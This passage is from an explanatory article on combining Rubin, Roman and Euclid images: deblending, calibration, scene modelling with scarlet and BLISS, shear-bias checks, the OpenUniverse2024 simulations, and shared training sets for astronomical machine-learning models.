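Unrecognised blends are rarer but more damaging. *SCARLET* (Melchior, Moolekamp and colleagues, 2018) cites a comparison of images of one galaxy cluster from Hubble and from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii. The Subaru images were about as sharp and deep as Rubin's final ones should be, and 14% of the galaxies in them were unrecognised blends. *Simulation-Based Inference for Probabilistic Galaxy Detection and Deblending* (Mendoza, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) cites other estimates for Rubin of up to 30%, and a simulation in which unrecognised blends shifted Rubin's measurement of how strongly matter clumps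 together by more than twice its statistical error.

### Matching positions, brightness and blur

To align images, astronomers usually compare the stars in them with the positions measured by Gaia, after allowing for the stars' motion since Gaia measured them. Euclid's MER pipeline (short for "merge") is the software that combines Euclid's images with images from telescopes on the ground. *Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Kümmel, Romelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one typical part of the survey, the pipeline's positions agree with Gaia's to within 10 milliarcseconds on average, except where an image is less than half full of data.

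That is a tenth of a pixel on the pipeline's grid, which is good enough for most purposes but less adequate for blends. If the two stars in the example are equally bright and Rubin's image is misaligned with Roman's positions by 10 milliarcseconds along the line joining the stars, the fit assigns about 6% of one star's light to the other. More exposures would not reduce this error.

When images are misaligned, subtracting the fitted model normally leaves a bright patch on one side of each star and a dark patch on the other. In a close blend, however, the model divides the light wrongly between the overlapping objects, which cancels part of that pattern, so isolated stars nearby show the misalignment more clearly.

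The brightness measurements also need a common scale, because each camera records light in its own units. Astronomers can rely on each survey's internal calibration or check all the surveys against the same stars. Rau and colleagues want the surveys checked against the same stars, since two scales may each be consistent and still disagree. Astronomers can also compare the images directly. *The MUSE Hubble Ultra Deep Field Survey* (2017) describes how astronomers blurred Hubble images to match those from MUSE, an instrument on the Very Large Telescope in Chile. They then solved for the shift in position, the scale factor and the constant offset in brightness that brought the two into agreement.

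A mismatch makes ordinary stars appear the wrong colour. Kümmel and colleagues predicted how bright Gaia's stars should appear through each filter and compared the predictions with the pipeline's measurements. In two sample regions, the average difference was about 2% in Euclid's visible band but between 3% and 12% in the infrared bands, depending on the measurement method. A software bug that the team found only after processing the data caused part of the difference, and the predictions may have contributed too because they rest on theoretical spectra. Measuring supernova distances requires much closer agreement.

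Software can handle differences in blur in three ways. The first is to blur every image to match the worst one, so that a circle of fixed size captures the same share of an object's light in each. Euclid's pipeline does this for one of its measurements, although it gives up the sharp images' main advantage. The second is to keep the images as they are and correct each brightness for the light that falls outside the circle, as in *The LOFAR Two Metre Sky Survey* (2020). This correction is straightforward for stars, but for galaxies it depends on the object's shape. The third is to include each image's PSF in the model of the scene, which keeps all the detail but relies heavily on an accurate PSF.

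The simplest test of a PSF model is to compare its width with that of real stars. In Euclid's trial release of 2025, the infrared PSFs were between 1.75% and 3.5% too wide, but a new method has since made this error much smaller. Euclid's pipeline also can't handle a PSF image more than 5 arcseconds across, so it trims the faint outer parts of anything larger. For the trial release, the software rescaled the trimmed PSF as if it contained all of a star's light. The fit therefore missed any light outside the trimmed area, and the error reached about 10% in one ground-based filter. The pipeline no longer rescales the trimmed PSF, so the fit now allows for the missing light.

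### Flagging what isn't in the sky

Cameras also record things that are not in the sky. In an infrared detector, the afterglow of a bright star can last into the next exposure, and cosmic rays leave streaks or, in some detectors, round blobs called snowballs. Rau and colleagues argue that each team understands the faults of its own camera and that outsiders cannot reliably reconstruct that knowledge. They therefore want the teams to pool what they know and mark faults with the same codes.

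A missed detector fault causes more trouble when images from two telescopes are combined. A snowball appears in one telescope's images but not in the other's, as does a very cool star or a very distant supernova. Anyone searching for such stars or supernovae would have to pick them out from the missed faults of both cameras.

Marking too much can also lose good data. Euclid's masks around bright stars cover about 1% to 5% of an image in the wide survey, and up to 15% in one of the deep fields, where exposures at different angles spread the spikes of light around each star in more directions. Another part of the pipeline, trained on simulations made before launch, estimates how likely each source is to be false. Astronomers who used the results found that it rejected sources too readily and suggested raising the cut-off from a probability of 0.5 to 0.7.

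Some faults are easier to find in total counts than in single images. For example, showers of protons from the Sun spoiled some of Euclid's visible-light exposures, and Kümmel and colleagues could spot the affected areas by their unusually large number of infrared detections.

### The common grid

A telescope never points in exactly the same direction twice, so the pixels of successive exposures don't line up. Before adding exposures, software has to lay each one on a fixed grid and calculate every new pixel from several old ones. In the simplest case, the new grid is shifted half a pixel across and half a pixel up, and each new pixel is the average of four old ones. This halves the random scatter from pixel to pixel, so the image looks half as noisy.

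The improvement is only apparent, because neighbouring new pixels share some of the same old pixels, which links their errors. The noise in the total over a large area has not changed. Calculating the error on a galaxy's brightness from the scatter of single pixels, as if they were independent, gives half the true figure. To find the real noise, Kümmel and colleagues measured the light in randomly placed circles of blank sky, 2 arcseconds across. If the light varies more between circles than it would if the pixels were independent, the pixels' errors are linked.

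The surveys have many grids to choose from. Euclid's pipeline uses pixels of 0.1 arcseconds in square tiles 32 arcminutes wide. Its tiles for the deep fields are only 17 arcminutes wide, because the many exposures there would otherwise overwhelm its computers. Subaru's Hyper Suprime-Cam, whose software shares its origins with Rubin's, uses large areas called tracts. Its pipeline divides each tract into 81 patches of 4,200 by 4,200 pixels, according to *Deep Optical Imaging of the COSMOS Field with Hyper Suprime-Cam* (2017). Both layouts work well within their own survey, but their pixels and edges fall in different places.

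Reconciling two grids afterwards means either resampling the coadds or adding the exposures again, and the second option involves processing far more data. Over the roughly 5,000 square degrees that Roman will cover, Rubin's coadds contain about 1.6 trillion 0.2-arcsecond pixels in each filter, or 10 trillion in all six. Resampling them is feasible, though it blurs the image a little further. Rubin is due to photograph each point about 800 times in ten years, so adding the exposures again would mean processing some 1,300 trillion pixels, more than 130 times as many. The teams would also have to remake and recheck the PSF models, masks and catalogues that go with the coadds.

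### Finding, separating and measuring

Suppose software accepts an object only if its signal is at least five times the noise. A galaxy whose signal is four times the noise in both the Rubin and the Roman image would be missing from both catalogues. If the software first adds the images with suitable weights, the signal rises to 4 × √2, or about 5.7, times the noise, which is enough to detect the galaxy. The best weights depend on the galaxy's colour, so a sum designed for typical galaxies will be less sensitive to unusually red or blue ones.

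Euclid's pipeline searches the visible-light image and the sum of the three infrared images separately, then merges the two lists of objects. It does not search the ground-based images, so a faint blue galaxy that appears only in them never enters the catalogue. *Rubin-Euclid Derived Data Products* (2022) recommended studying joint detection and deblending for those two telescopes, using simulations and images of a shared deep field. It also allowed for withholding joint models, or making them less sharp or sensitive, if they gave away too much of one survey's distinctive advantage, although this would remove much of the benefit of combining the data.

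Software can also count one spiral galaxy as several objects by treating its bright knots as separate galaxies. A large galaxy may also extend past the edge of a tile, so that the pipeline analyzes only part of it. Euclid's team has listed about 165,000 large objects that might need enlarged or special tiles, but it did not process any of the special tiles for the November release.

After detecting the objects, the software has to divide the light among them. SExtractor, one of the most widely used programs, assigns every pixel to a single object, which is wrong where two galaxies overlap. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey's software instead split the light in each pixel between objects. It built a template for each object by assuming the object looked the same when rotated by 180 degrees. This often worked, but Melchior and colleagues note that it struggled with three objects in a row, because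 the outer two looked like symmetrical parts of the middle one.

Fitting all the objects at once is more demanding than dividing the pixels among them, but it gives more realistic error estimates. *Modeling Techniques for Measuring Galaxy Properties in Multi-Epoch Surveys* (2011) pointed out that dividing the pixels treats the division as certain, when it may be the largest source of error. The two stars in Rubin's images are an example of this. The signs of a bad separation are light left over after subtracting the model, or neighbouring objects with implausible and opposite colours.

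The last step is to measure each object's brightness and shape. Disagreement between methods is the best warning of an error here. Euclid's pipeline measures brightness in several ways, and the bug mentioned above accounts for most of the difference between two of them in the infrared. It mainly affected bright, star-like sources. The release still contains the faulty measurements, and Kümmel and colleagues advise caution in using them.

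### Using the sharp image as a guide

For forced photometry in the Great Observatories Origins Deep Survey (GOODS), software cut each galaxy out of the Hubble image and blurred the cut-out to match the Spitzer image, in which stars appeared more than ten times as wide. It then adjusted the brightnesses of all the blurred cut-outs together until their sum matched the Spitzer image. This is the two-star calculation with galaxies in place of stars, and it benefits in the same way from knowing the positions.

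The method assumes that a galaxy has the same shape in infrared as in visible light, but many spirals have red centres and blue arms. An object missing from the Hubble image also spoils the measurements of its neighbours, because the fit assigns some of the missing object's infrared light to them and leaves the rest as a smudge.

Astronomers have since used forced photometry on a much larger scale than in GOODS. *Disentangling transients and their host galaxies with scarlet2* (Ward, Melchior and colleagues, 2024) mentions a project that used Sloan images to measure 400 million sources in the blurry images of WISE, another infrared space telescope. Rau and colleagues call joint processing of the three surveys "a different class of challenge" from GOODS. That is fair for a full joint fit, but forced photometry has already worked on a large part of the sky. For stars, whose shape is known in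 advance, it also provides most of the benefit.

Euclid's MER pipeline includes a modern version of the GOODS method. It has now processed about 1,900 square degrees, combining Euclid's four bands with images from several ground-based surveys, including the Dark Energy Survey and Pan-STARRS. Euclid needs them because its single broad visible band says little about a galaxy's colour. For each object, the pipeline provides

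- the light within circles of four sizes, after blurring all the images to match the worst;
- the brightness of a cut-out from the Euclid image, blurred and fitted to each of the other images, as in GOODS;
- the brightness of a smooth mathematical galaxy profile fitted to each image.

In a deep field that astronomers have studied for decades, all three methods agreed well with an independent catalogue, though they made galaxies slightly too bright. This is the best evidence so far that the alignment steps work on real images over a large area. It is weaker evidence for the rest of what Rau and colleagues propose, because the pipeline does not yet use Rubin's images. It also uses ground-based images to measure objects' brightness, but not to detect the objects or determine their shapes. This suits the older surveys, most of which are shallower than Euclid, but would waste much of Rubin's depth.

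### Modelling the whole scene with scarlet

Scene modelling uses all the images to work out each object's shape as well as its brightness. The program scarlet, which Melchior and colleagues introduced, describes the image in band *b* as

*Y*_b = Σ_k *a*_kb (*P*_b ∗ *S*_k) + noise

Here *S*_k is the shape of object *k*, stored as a small picture, and *a*_kb is its brightness in band *b*. The ∗ stands for blurring by that band's PSF, *P*_b, and Σ_k sums over all the objects. Each object has the same shape in every band and only its brightness changes, so a galaxy with a red centre and blue arms needs two components, each with its own colour.

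Much of the information used to separate overlapping galaxies comes from their colours. Suppose one galaxy is three times as bright in the red filter as in the blue, and its neighbour is twice as bright in the blue as in the red. A pixel where they overlap has a value of 100 in both filters. If the red galaxy contributes *x* in the blue filter and the blue galaxy contributes *y* in the red filter, then *x* + 2*y* = 100 and 3*x* + *y* = 100. The only solution is *x* = 20 and *y* = 40, so the red galaxy supplies 20 of the blue light and 60 of the red. If the two galaxies had the same colour, both equations would give the same information and any division of the light would fit.

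In practice scarlet has to estimate the colours too. A shape 50 pixels wide and 50 high has 2,500 unknowns, one for each pixel. Six images of that size contain 15,000 measurements, so the shapes of six overlapping objects already have as many unknowns as there are measurements. The program therefore restricts the shapes. No pixel may be negative, brightness has to fall with distance from the centre, and opposite sides of an object have to match.

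The fit begins with a list of objects and a rough guess for each. Holding the shapes fixed, scarlet changes the brightnesses slightly to reduce the mismatch with the images. It then holds the brightnesses fixed and does the same for the shapes. After each change it adjusts the result to satisfy the restrictions, and it repeats the cycle until the changes become negligible. The program also fixes the sum of each object's brightnesses, because doubling the values in a shape and halving its brightnesses would give the same picture.

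In simulated crowded scenes, scarlet recovered brightnesses, colours and shapes better than the Sloan method as adapted for Hyper Suprime-Cam. But if a galaxy is missing from the list of objects scarlet fits, its neighbours' models absorb some of its light, much as in forced photometry. Melchior and colleagues suggest looking for light left over after the fit and adding a new object there. This will work for some blends, but not for two stars that leave almost no light behind.

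#### Images with different pixels

The original program needed all its images on one grid. *Joint survey processing* (Joseph, Melchior and Moolekamp, 2021) removed that requirement by giving the model of the scene its own fine grid. To compare the model with a Rubin image, the software uses a single mathematical operation to blur the model to Rubin's PSF and calculate what each Rubin pixel should contain. It does the same for Euclid with a different PSF and pixel size. This leaves the images unchanged, so the comparison adds no new correlations between the errors of neighbouring pixels.

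In tests on simulated Euclid and Rubin images, this operation reduced interpolation errors by at least a factor of ten compared with the standard settings of GalSim, a widely used simulation program. Across a range of blends, joint models of galaxies were up to ten times as accurate as models from either survey alone, but the typical gain must be smaller.

Scene modelling also makes a common coadd grid less urgent than Rau and colleagues suggest, because astronomers could fit Rubin and Roman images together even if the images were on different grids. Forced photometry and Euclid's pipeline would benefit more from a shared grid.

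*Joint multiband deconvolution for Euclid and Vera C. Rubin images* (2025) instead uses Euclid images to sharpen the Rubin images. For an example galaxy, this worked better than sharpening each band separately. A neural network then removes the noise, so it is important to check that the network hasn't removed or invented faint detail.

#### What scarlet2 changes

Real galaxies often break scarlet's rules. Spiral arms are brighter than the gaps inside them, and a disturbed galaxy may not be symmetrical. The newer program scarlet2 can replace the rules with a neural network trained on images of galaxies. During the fit, the network pushes each shape towards a plausible one, which helps most when the object is faint or heavily blended. scarlet2 can also run on graphics processors for speed, and it can estimate the uncertainty in each object's brightness, position and shape by trying many combinations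 of them.

Ward and colleagues extended scarlet2 to objects that change. In one test, they simulated a supernova and its galaxy in 45 Rubin-like images, taken in three filters on 15 dates. The program had to find one unchanging galaxy and one point of light whose brightness could vary. It recovered the supernova's brightness accurately even when the supernova lay at the galaxy's centre. When they replaced the flexible model of the galaxy with a standard smooth profile, it was too faint in the middle and too bright outside. A central supernova therefore came out too bright and an off-centre one too faint.

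The network can also introduce errors. The one in this test was trained on galaxies from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey with one-arcsecond pixels, so its training images lacked fine detail. That was adequate for Rubin-like images of simple galaxies, but a joint fit with Roman would need a network trained on images as sharp as Roman's. Ward and colleagues also applied the program to real images from the Zwicky survey and from Hyper Suprime-Cam, but only one survey at a time. The program can accept ground and space images together, but this still needs a convincing demonstration on real data.

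### When the number of objects is uncertain

Forced photometry, Euclid's pipeline and scarlet all start from a fixed list of objects. For the worst blends, that list is the most doubtful part. Mendoza and colleagues developed BLISS, a program that gives the probability that each object exists.

BLISS divides an image into tiles one arcsecond wide. For each tile, a neural network uses the surrounding 10 or so arcseconds to estimate the probability that an object is centred there, along with its likely position. A second network classifies the object as a star or a galaxy, and a third reconstructs the galaxy without its neighbours. The networks learnt from simulated images for which the right answers were known.

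BLISS can use the probabilities to draw up 100 different lists of objects. An object with a probability of 30% appears in about 30 of them. The program separates the light and measures the brightness once for each list, then averages the results. An ordinary catalogue would leave out the 30% object, and all its light would count towards its neighbours.

Mendoza and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated images, each with a fairly bright galaxy in the centre. For the most heavily blended galaxies, the median error in brightness was about 16%. Using only the objects with a probability above 50% raised it to about 160%, and using a list from a version of SExtractor raised it to about 400%. The same network separated the light in all three cases, so the improvement came from the lists of objects. The improvement was much smaller for galaxies with little blending, which are the majority.

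The images were much simpler than real ones. They had one filter, smooth galaxies, a PSF that never changed and no clustering, although real galaxies tend to be close together. The central galaxy was also always in the middle of its tile, where BLISS works best. Near the edge of a tile, the estimated probability can fall below 50% even for an object that is easy to see. The uncertainty is also incomplete, because the network that reconstructs a galaxy produces only one reconstruction for each list.

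Each tile can hold only one object, so BLISS would not help much with the two stars 0.3 arcseconds apart. At a random position and angle, they would fall in the same tile about 65% of the time, and BLISS would treat them as one. Smaller tiles would make this happen less often, and sharper images would show the two stars separately. BLISS can't yet use images in several filters or from several telescopes, though Mendoza and colleagues plan to add more filters and train it on more realistic galaxies.

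Processing speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. BLISS processes a million pixels in seconds on one graphics processor. Rubin's main survey area contains about 5.8 trillion pixels in each filter, so at five seconds per million pixels, a single processor would take about 11 months to process the area in one filter.

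## Checking that the combined measurements are right

Fast software can also repeat a mistake across an entire survey. If a fit divides the light of two stars wrongly, usually only the measurements of those two stars are affected. The same small error in the measurements of a billion galaxies is much harder to notice, and it changes the cosmological result. Rau and colleagues warn that a joint shear catalogue may contain "a bias absent from either input catalog", and that astronomers have no shared tools for finding its source.

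### How two sound catalogues can make a faulty one

The choice of galaxies alone can cause such an error. Suppose half the galaxies in Rubin's catalogue are bright and their measured shear is 1% too low, while the other half are faint and theirs is 1% too high. The errors cancel over the whole catalogue. Astronomers then keep only the galaxies that Euclid also detected, which removes half of the faint ones. Two-thirds of the remaining galaxies are bright, so the average shear is now 0.33% too low, although no individual measurement has changed. The same can happen to Euclid's catalogue.

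Zhang, Li and Hoekstra (2025), in *Blending effects on shear measurement synergy between Euclid-like and LSST-like surveys*, simulated Rubin-like and Euclid-like images of the same galaxies. In both sets, the shear error grew quickly for fainter galaxies. Blending made it noticeably worse in the Rubin-like images but hardly changed it in the Euclid-like ones. Among faint galaxies, the Rubin-like images still gave the smaller error because they were deeper. A correction that suits one survey's catalogue will therefore not be quite right for a different mix of galaxies, or for a joint fit that weights the two telescopes differently.

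Mismatched brightness scales have a similar effect on colours. If Rubin's scale differs from Roman's by 3%, colours within each survey are still right, but any colour that compares a Rubin filter with a Roman filter is off by 3%, which can shift photometric redshifts.

In the same simulations, merging the catalogues to include every galaxy that either survey detected gave 44 usable galaxies per square arcminute for weak lensing, compared with 39 for Rubin alone and 30 for Euclid alone. Zhang and colleagues left joint pixel processing for later work, but they cite an earlier simulation of isolated galaxies in which it differed from catalogue merging by only about 5% in the number of usable galaxies. Blending may widen that gap. Unless it does, the case for joint pixel processing in weak lensing depends mainly on reducing systematic errors, so checking for those errors is as important as the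 processing itself.

### Why the error can look like new physics

Astronomers usually describe shear errors with two numbers:

measured shear = (1 + *m*) × true shear + *c*

The additive error *c* pushes every measured shape in the same direction, for instance because the PSF is slightly elongated. It is fairly easy to find because real shears point in all directions, so their average over a large area should be close to zero. If the measured average is not, that reveals *c*. The multiplicative error *m* makes every shear too large or too small by the same proportion. This leaves the average close to zero and the pattern on the sky unchanged, so *m* is much harder to detect from the catalogue.

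Lensing surveys compare the shapes of pairs of galaxies, so their signal depends on one shear multiplied by another. If the true shear is 0.01 and *m* is 1%, the measured shear is 0.0101, and the signal rises from 0.0001 to 0.000102, an error of 2%. *The LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration (DESC) Science Requirements Document* (2018) limits the uncertainty in *m* to 0.3% for Rubin's ten-year survey, which corresponds to 0.6% in the signal. An *m* of 1% is more than three times the 0.3% limit.

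A cosmologist who didn't know about the error would conclude that matter is more clumped than it is. The lensing signal is roughly proportional to the square of *S*₈, the usual measure of clumping, so a signal 2% too strong makes *S*₈ about 1% too high. If *m* also changes with distance, clumping appears to have grown faster or slower than it did, and a difference in growth rate is one of the effects astronomers look for when they study dark energy.

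Past surveys have needed corrections of this kind. The Dark Energy Survey (DES) and the Kilo-Degree Survey (KiDS) both measured weak lensing with telescopes in Chile. *DES Y3 + KiDS-1000* (Abbott, Aguena and colleagues, 2023) lists the values of *m* that the DES team found after its first round of calibration. They range from −0.6% for the nearest group of galaxies to −3.7% for the most distant. Without correction, the signal would have been about 1% too weak for the nearest group and about 7% too weak for the most distant.

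For years, lensing surveys found values of *S*₈ between one and three standard errors below the prediction from the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Cosmologists disagreed about whether the cause was chance, measurement error or new physics. According to Zhang and colleagues, the final KiDS analysis reduced the difference to 0.73 standard errors, which suggests that systematic errors explain much of the earlier discrepancy.

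### Testing on a simulated sky

Astronomers measure *m* by simulating galaxies whose true shear they know. Suppose they apply a shear of +0.0283 to one set of images and −0.0283 to another, and their software measures averages of +0.0280 and −0.0274. The two results differ by 0.0554 when they should differ by 0.0566, so *m* is −2.1%. Their midpoint should be zero but is 0.0003, so *c* is 0.0003. Zhang and colleagues used shears of this size and also simulated each galaxy a second time, rotated by 90 degrees, so that the galaxies' own shapes would cancel.

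The same approach works for several telescopes if software passes one simulated sky through a separate model of each telescope's optics, noise and pattern of observations. If the joint measurement is wrong, astronomers can look for the cause by repeating the measurement with one complication removed, such as blending or an uncertain PSF.

Troxel, Lin and colleagues (2022) produced the first large simulation of this kind for Rubin and Roman, described in *A Joint Roman Space Telescope and Rubin Observatory Synthetic Wide-Field Imaging Survey*. As a check, they subtracted Roman's image of one area from Rubin's image at a similar wavelength and found no sign of misalignment. They also found that 20–30% of the fairly bright objects in Rubin's catalogue appeared as two or more objects in Roman's images.

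Its successor is *OpenUniverse2024* (Alarcon, Aldoroty and colleagues, 2025), which covers a larger area and adds many objects that change over time.

| | Troxel and colleagues | Alarcon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Area with images from both telescopes | 20 square degrees | About 70 square degrees |
| Galaxies in the simulated sky | 33 million | 117 million |
| Stars | 218,000 | 1.3 million |
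| Supernovae and other transients | Supernovae in Rubin's images only | 1.4 million, for both telescopes |
| Rubin observations | Five years | Five years, at half the intended exposure |
| Roman observations | An early plan for the main imaging survey | Early plans for the main imaging and supernova surveys |

#### How the team built OpenUniverse2024

The team started from an existing simulation of how matter clumps under gravity. They placed galaxies in the clumps and gave each one a central bulge, a disc and bright knots of young stars, each with its own colours. They then traced light through the simulated matter to work out how much lensing would distort each galaxy. The Rubin and Roman software read the same catalogue, so each object had the same properties in both sets of images.

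For Rubin, the software followed a planned sequence of exposures and modeled the atmosphere, optics and camera, and the team processed the resulting images with Rubin's own pipeline. For Roman, they simulated 16,956 exposures of the wide survey and a separate 12-square-degree field that the telescope photographed every five days to find supernovae. They made coadds of the wide-survey exposures for only one square degree, and Roman's official pipeline was not yet ready to process the images.

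The result is about 400 terabytes of public data, including 4 million images. Producing it took all of Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, shortly before the laboratory retired the machine. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *New simulated universe previews panoramas from NASA's Roman Telescope* reports that the work took nine days and would have taken more than 6,000 years on a typical computer.

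In an early test, software for Roman recovered the brightness of a simulated supernova to within about 1%. The supernova was bright and well separated from its neighbours, so this was an easy case. The simulated galaxies' colours follow the same trends as those of real galaxies, but their infrared colours vary too little, which could make photometric redshifts look more reliable than they will be for real galaxies.

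The simulation is also small for testing shear. At 50 usable galaxies per square arcminute, its 70 square degrees contain about 12.6 million galaxies. Variation in the galaxies' own shapes leaves a random error of about 0.00008 in the average shear. For a shear of 0.01, that is a 0.8% error, nearly three times the limit on *m*. Rotated copies of the galaxies would reduce this error but require another set of images. Alarcon and colleagues warn that the area may be too small for some lensing studies.

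#### Mistakes in the simulation

Alarcon and colleagues published a list of the mistakes they had found. The most obvious is that each Rubin exposure lasts 15 seconds instead of 30, because they misread the database of planned observations. A software bug also altered the brightness of Roman's objects, typically by 0.1–0.2% but by as much as 1% for the faintest.

Another mistake is much like the errors the simulation should help find. The team used one version of Rubin's filter data to calculate the brightness of stars and galaxies, and a later version for supernovae and other transients. Either version would have been usable alone, but using both shifted the transients' brightness relative to the stars by up to 0.28 magnitudes, or nearly 30%. Users can correct for this because both versions are on record.

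The team can't rerun the whole simulation without another supercomputer, so its mistakes carry over into later work. *Combining Rubin and Roman photometry and its implications for photometric redshift estimation* (2026), for example, relies on the 15-second exposures. The two telescopes' simulations could also share a mistaken assumption about galaxies. The software would then pass a test on simulated images but measure real galaxies incorrectly.

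#### The missing third telescope

In August 2026, Rau and colleagues wrote that no full set of simulations existed for Rubin, Roman and Euclid together, and none seems to have appeared since. Alarcon and colleagues had expected to release Euclid-like images of the OpenUniverse2024 sky in 2025. But IRSA, NASA's infrared archive, lists only Rubin and Roman data in its public release, *OpenUniverse 2024 Simulated Roman & Rubin Images*, and the Registry of Open Data on AWS describes the dataset as final.

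Newer simulations still cover only two of the telescopes at a time. *Robust Photometry for Roman High-Latitude Imaging Survey Cosmology* (2026) uses a more recent Roman simulation with matching Rubin images. *Probabilistic redshift estimation of undetected galaxies from multi-band background light maps* (2026) pairs Rubin with Euclid, but represents each PSF with a simple formula. These simulations can test much of the software, but they can't test what happens when the software uses a Euclid image to separate two galaxies in Rubin's images and the resulting colours also depend on Roman's brightness scale.

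### What happened when DES and KiDS joined forces

The closest precedent on real data is the joint analysis of DES and KiDS, which combined the lensing signals that the two teams had measured from their own catalogues. DES covered 4,143 square degrees and KiDS 777. Abbott and colleagues removed the area where the surveys overlapped, about 8% of the DES data, to avoid counting the same patch of sky twice. No galaxy's shape therefore came from both surveys.

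The teams analysed both surveys' signals with the same model of how matter clumps, the same treatment of gas that galaxies blow out, the same type of model for galaxies that line up without lensing, and the same fitting method. Each survey kept its own shape measurements, shear and redshift corrections, and way of summarising the signal. The teams checked that the two surveys agreed before they looked at the cosmological results, so those results could not influence their choices.

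| | *S*₈ |
|---|---|
| DES, as first published | 0.772 |
| KiDS, as first published | 0.759 |
| DES, with the shared theory | 0.802 |
| KiDS, with the shared theory | 0.763 |
| Both together | 0.790 |

The joint value is higher than either published value. A weighted average of those two would have been about 0.767, 1.6 standard errors below the joint value. The difference comes from the analysis choices. When Abbott and colleagues replaced their model of how galaxies line up with the more flexible one that DES had originally used, the joint value fell to 0.771 and its uncertainty grew by 35%. That one change moved *S*₈ as much as a 2.4% error in every shear would have.

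The agreement between the surveys was also a weak test of their calibration. Their separate values of *S*₈ differ by 0.039, with a combined uncertainty of about 0.034, or 4%. A 1% mismatch in shear would have gone unnoticed, though it is more than three times Rubin's limit of 0.3%.

Rau and colleagues cite this analysis because it ruled out a uniform calibration even with both teams involved. They attribute the decision to what the collaborations were "scoped to do". Abbott and colleagues did say that re-examining the calibrations was beyond their scope, but they also gave technical reasons. DES measured shapes on stacked images and KiDS on single exposures, so applying one team's method to the other's data would have been difficult. They added that many lensing researchers thought a pixel-level comparison would not be worth the effort, because both teams had already tested their methods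 on realistic simulations. That view was reasonable for surveys with shear uncertainties of about 1–2%, but it is harder to defend at 0.3%.

An error can survive such tests. After the joint analysis had begun, astronomers found a fault in the program that measured KiDS's galaxy shapes, and fixing it halved the average value of *c*. Together with other improvements, the fix made the theory fit the data much better. *S*₈ hardly changed, but nobody could have known that before correcting the fault.

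In *A Unified Catalog-level Reanalysis of Stage-III Cosmic Shear Surveys*, Longley, Chang and colleagues (2022) had already applied shared modelling choices to earlier DES data, KiDS and the Hyper Suprime-Cam survey. Their values of *S*₈ ranged from 0.777 to 0.791, depending on the model and on how they treated the overlap between KiDS and Hyper Suprime-Cam. These values are close to the DES and KiDS result but don't independently confirm it, because the two analyses share much of their data. Longley and colleagues also kept each survey's existing calibration. Both analyses showed how much the theory matters, but neither tested whether two surveys measure the same shear from the same galaxies.

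### A trial in Euclid Deep Field South

The trial that Rau and colleagues suggest in Euclid Deep Field South, where all three surveys overlap, could test that. Hemmati and colleagues have already combined real Rubin and Euclid images elsewhere, but their training area of about 0.2 square degrees is far too small for a shear test. *The contribution of the color space in LSST-like photometry* (2025) reports that a Roman science team is developing the scene-modelling program scarlet2 to detect and measure objects in Roman and Rubin images together. The team expects to release catalogues in 2027 and 2028. The trial in Euclid Deep Field South could also use scarlet2.

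The proposal doesn't set a pass mark. Reasonable checks would include the following.

| Check | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the fitted scene from each telescope's images | Only noise remains | Bright and dark pairs suggest misaligned images, and rings suggest a wrong PSF |
| Compare stars' colours across Rubin and Roman filters with predictions | They agree within the errors | A constant offset suggests mismatched brightness scales |
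| Average the shapes of all the galaxies | Close to zero | The average follows the shape of one telescope's PSF |
| Add a known shear of 0.01 to all the images and measure again | The average changes by between 0.00997 and 0.01003 | A larger or smaller change means that *m* exceeds 0.3% |
| Use the Rubin and Roman fit to predict Euclid's visible-light image | It matches the real image within the noise | Some objects are missing, or the fit has divided their light wrongly |

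The fourth check resembles the method DES used for its first round of calibration. It is needed because the field is too small to measure *m* from the natural shear. Even ten square degrees would contain only about 1.8 million usable galaxies, whose own shapes would leave an uncertainty of about 2%. Measuring the same galaxies before and after adding a shear largely removes that noise. For the last check, the software would have to exclude Euclid's images from the fit to keep them as an independent test.

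Passing all five would still not be enough for cosmology. Adding the same shear to a whole image treats two blended galaxies as if they were at the same distance, but real lensing distorts the farther one more. DES still needed corrections of up to 3.7% after using this method. Astronomers could look for wrong distances by comparing photometric redshifts with spectra, but Zhang and colleagues point out that spectroscopic samples may leave out blended galaxies, which most need checking.

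If the trial failed, astronomers could run the same software on simulated images of the field. An error that also appeared there would probably come from the software, and they could find its cause by simplifying the simulation one step at a time. If the error appeared only in the real images, they would have to look for something the simulation had left out, such as an unknown camera fault or a mistake in the PSF.

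## Building the shared training set and the AI models

Joint measurements that pass these checks would form the core of the shared training set. AI models trained on it could find objects and align them across the surveys, estimate galaxies' distances, tell camera faults from real signals, and pick out unusual objects. A search for unusual objects depends on recognising faults because most of what looks unusual in survey data comes from the instrument or the observing conditions, as Rau and colleagues point out.

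Strong gravitational lenses show how hard such a search is. In a strong lens, the gravity of one galaxy bends the light of another behind it into arcs or several separate images. Rubin's more than 20 billion galaxies should include about 120,000 lenses, according to a forecast cited in *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (Aubourg, Avestruz and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the group that will use Rubin to study dark energy. A program that recognised every lens and mistook only one ordinary galaxy in a thousand for a lens would still produce 20 million false candidates, and fewer than 1% of its candidates would be real. Sharp images from Euclid or Roman could rule out many of the false ones.

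### What the training set must contain

A model that will make measurements needs more than a large folder of images.

| Contents | Reason |
|---|---|
| Matched images of the same sky from all three telescopes | The model can learn how one object looks through different cameras |
| The full PSF of each image | Otherwise the model may treat blur as a property of the galaxy |
| Masks for camera faults, and maps of the sky background | Otherwise the model learns to reproduce the faults |
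| Uncertainties for pixels and measurements | Noisy data should count for less |
| Provenance, a record of the exposures, software and calibration behind each product | Users can trace an error and correct it |
| Benchmark tasks with known answers | Researchers can compare models on equal terms |

Provenance is what lets users of the OpenUniverse2024 simulation correct for its mismatched filter data.

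The main existing collection is the *Multimodal Universe* (Angeloudi, Audenaert and colleagues, 2024), which contains about 100 terabytes of public data from many surveys in a common format. Images take up 88 terabytes, and the rest includes spectra, catalogues and records of changing brightness. Rau and colleagues accept that it solves the problem of format, but object that it gathers the finished products of separate surveys. They want images of the same sky processed together.

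The overlap between the dataset's surveys is small. It has 139 million images from the Legacy Surveys, which cover a large part of the sky from the ground, but only 477,000 from Hyper Suprime-Cam, which are sharper and deeper. *Learning What's Real* (Mercader-Perez, Cuesta-Lazaro et al. 2026) used the galaxies with images from both, which number only about 100,000. By comparison, the 5,000 square degrees that Rubin and Roman will share contain about 900 million galaxies, assuming 50 per square arcminute.

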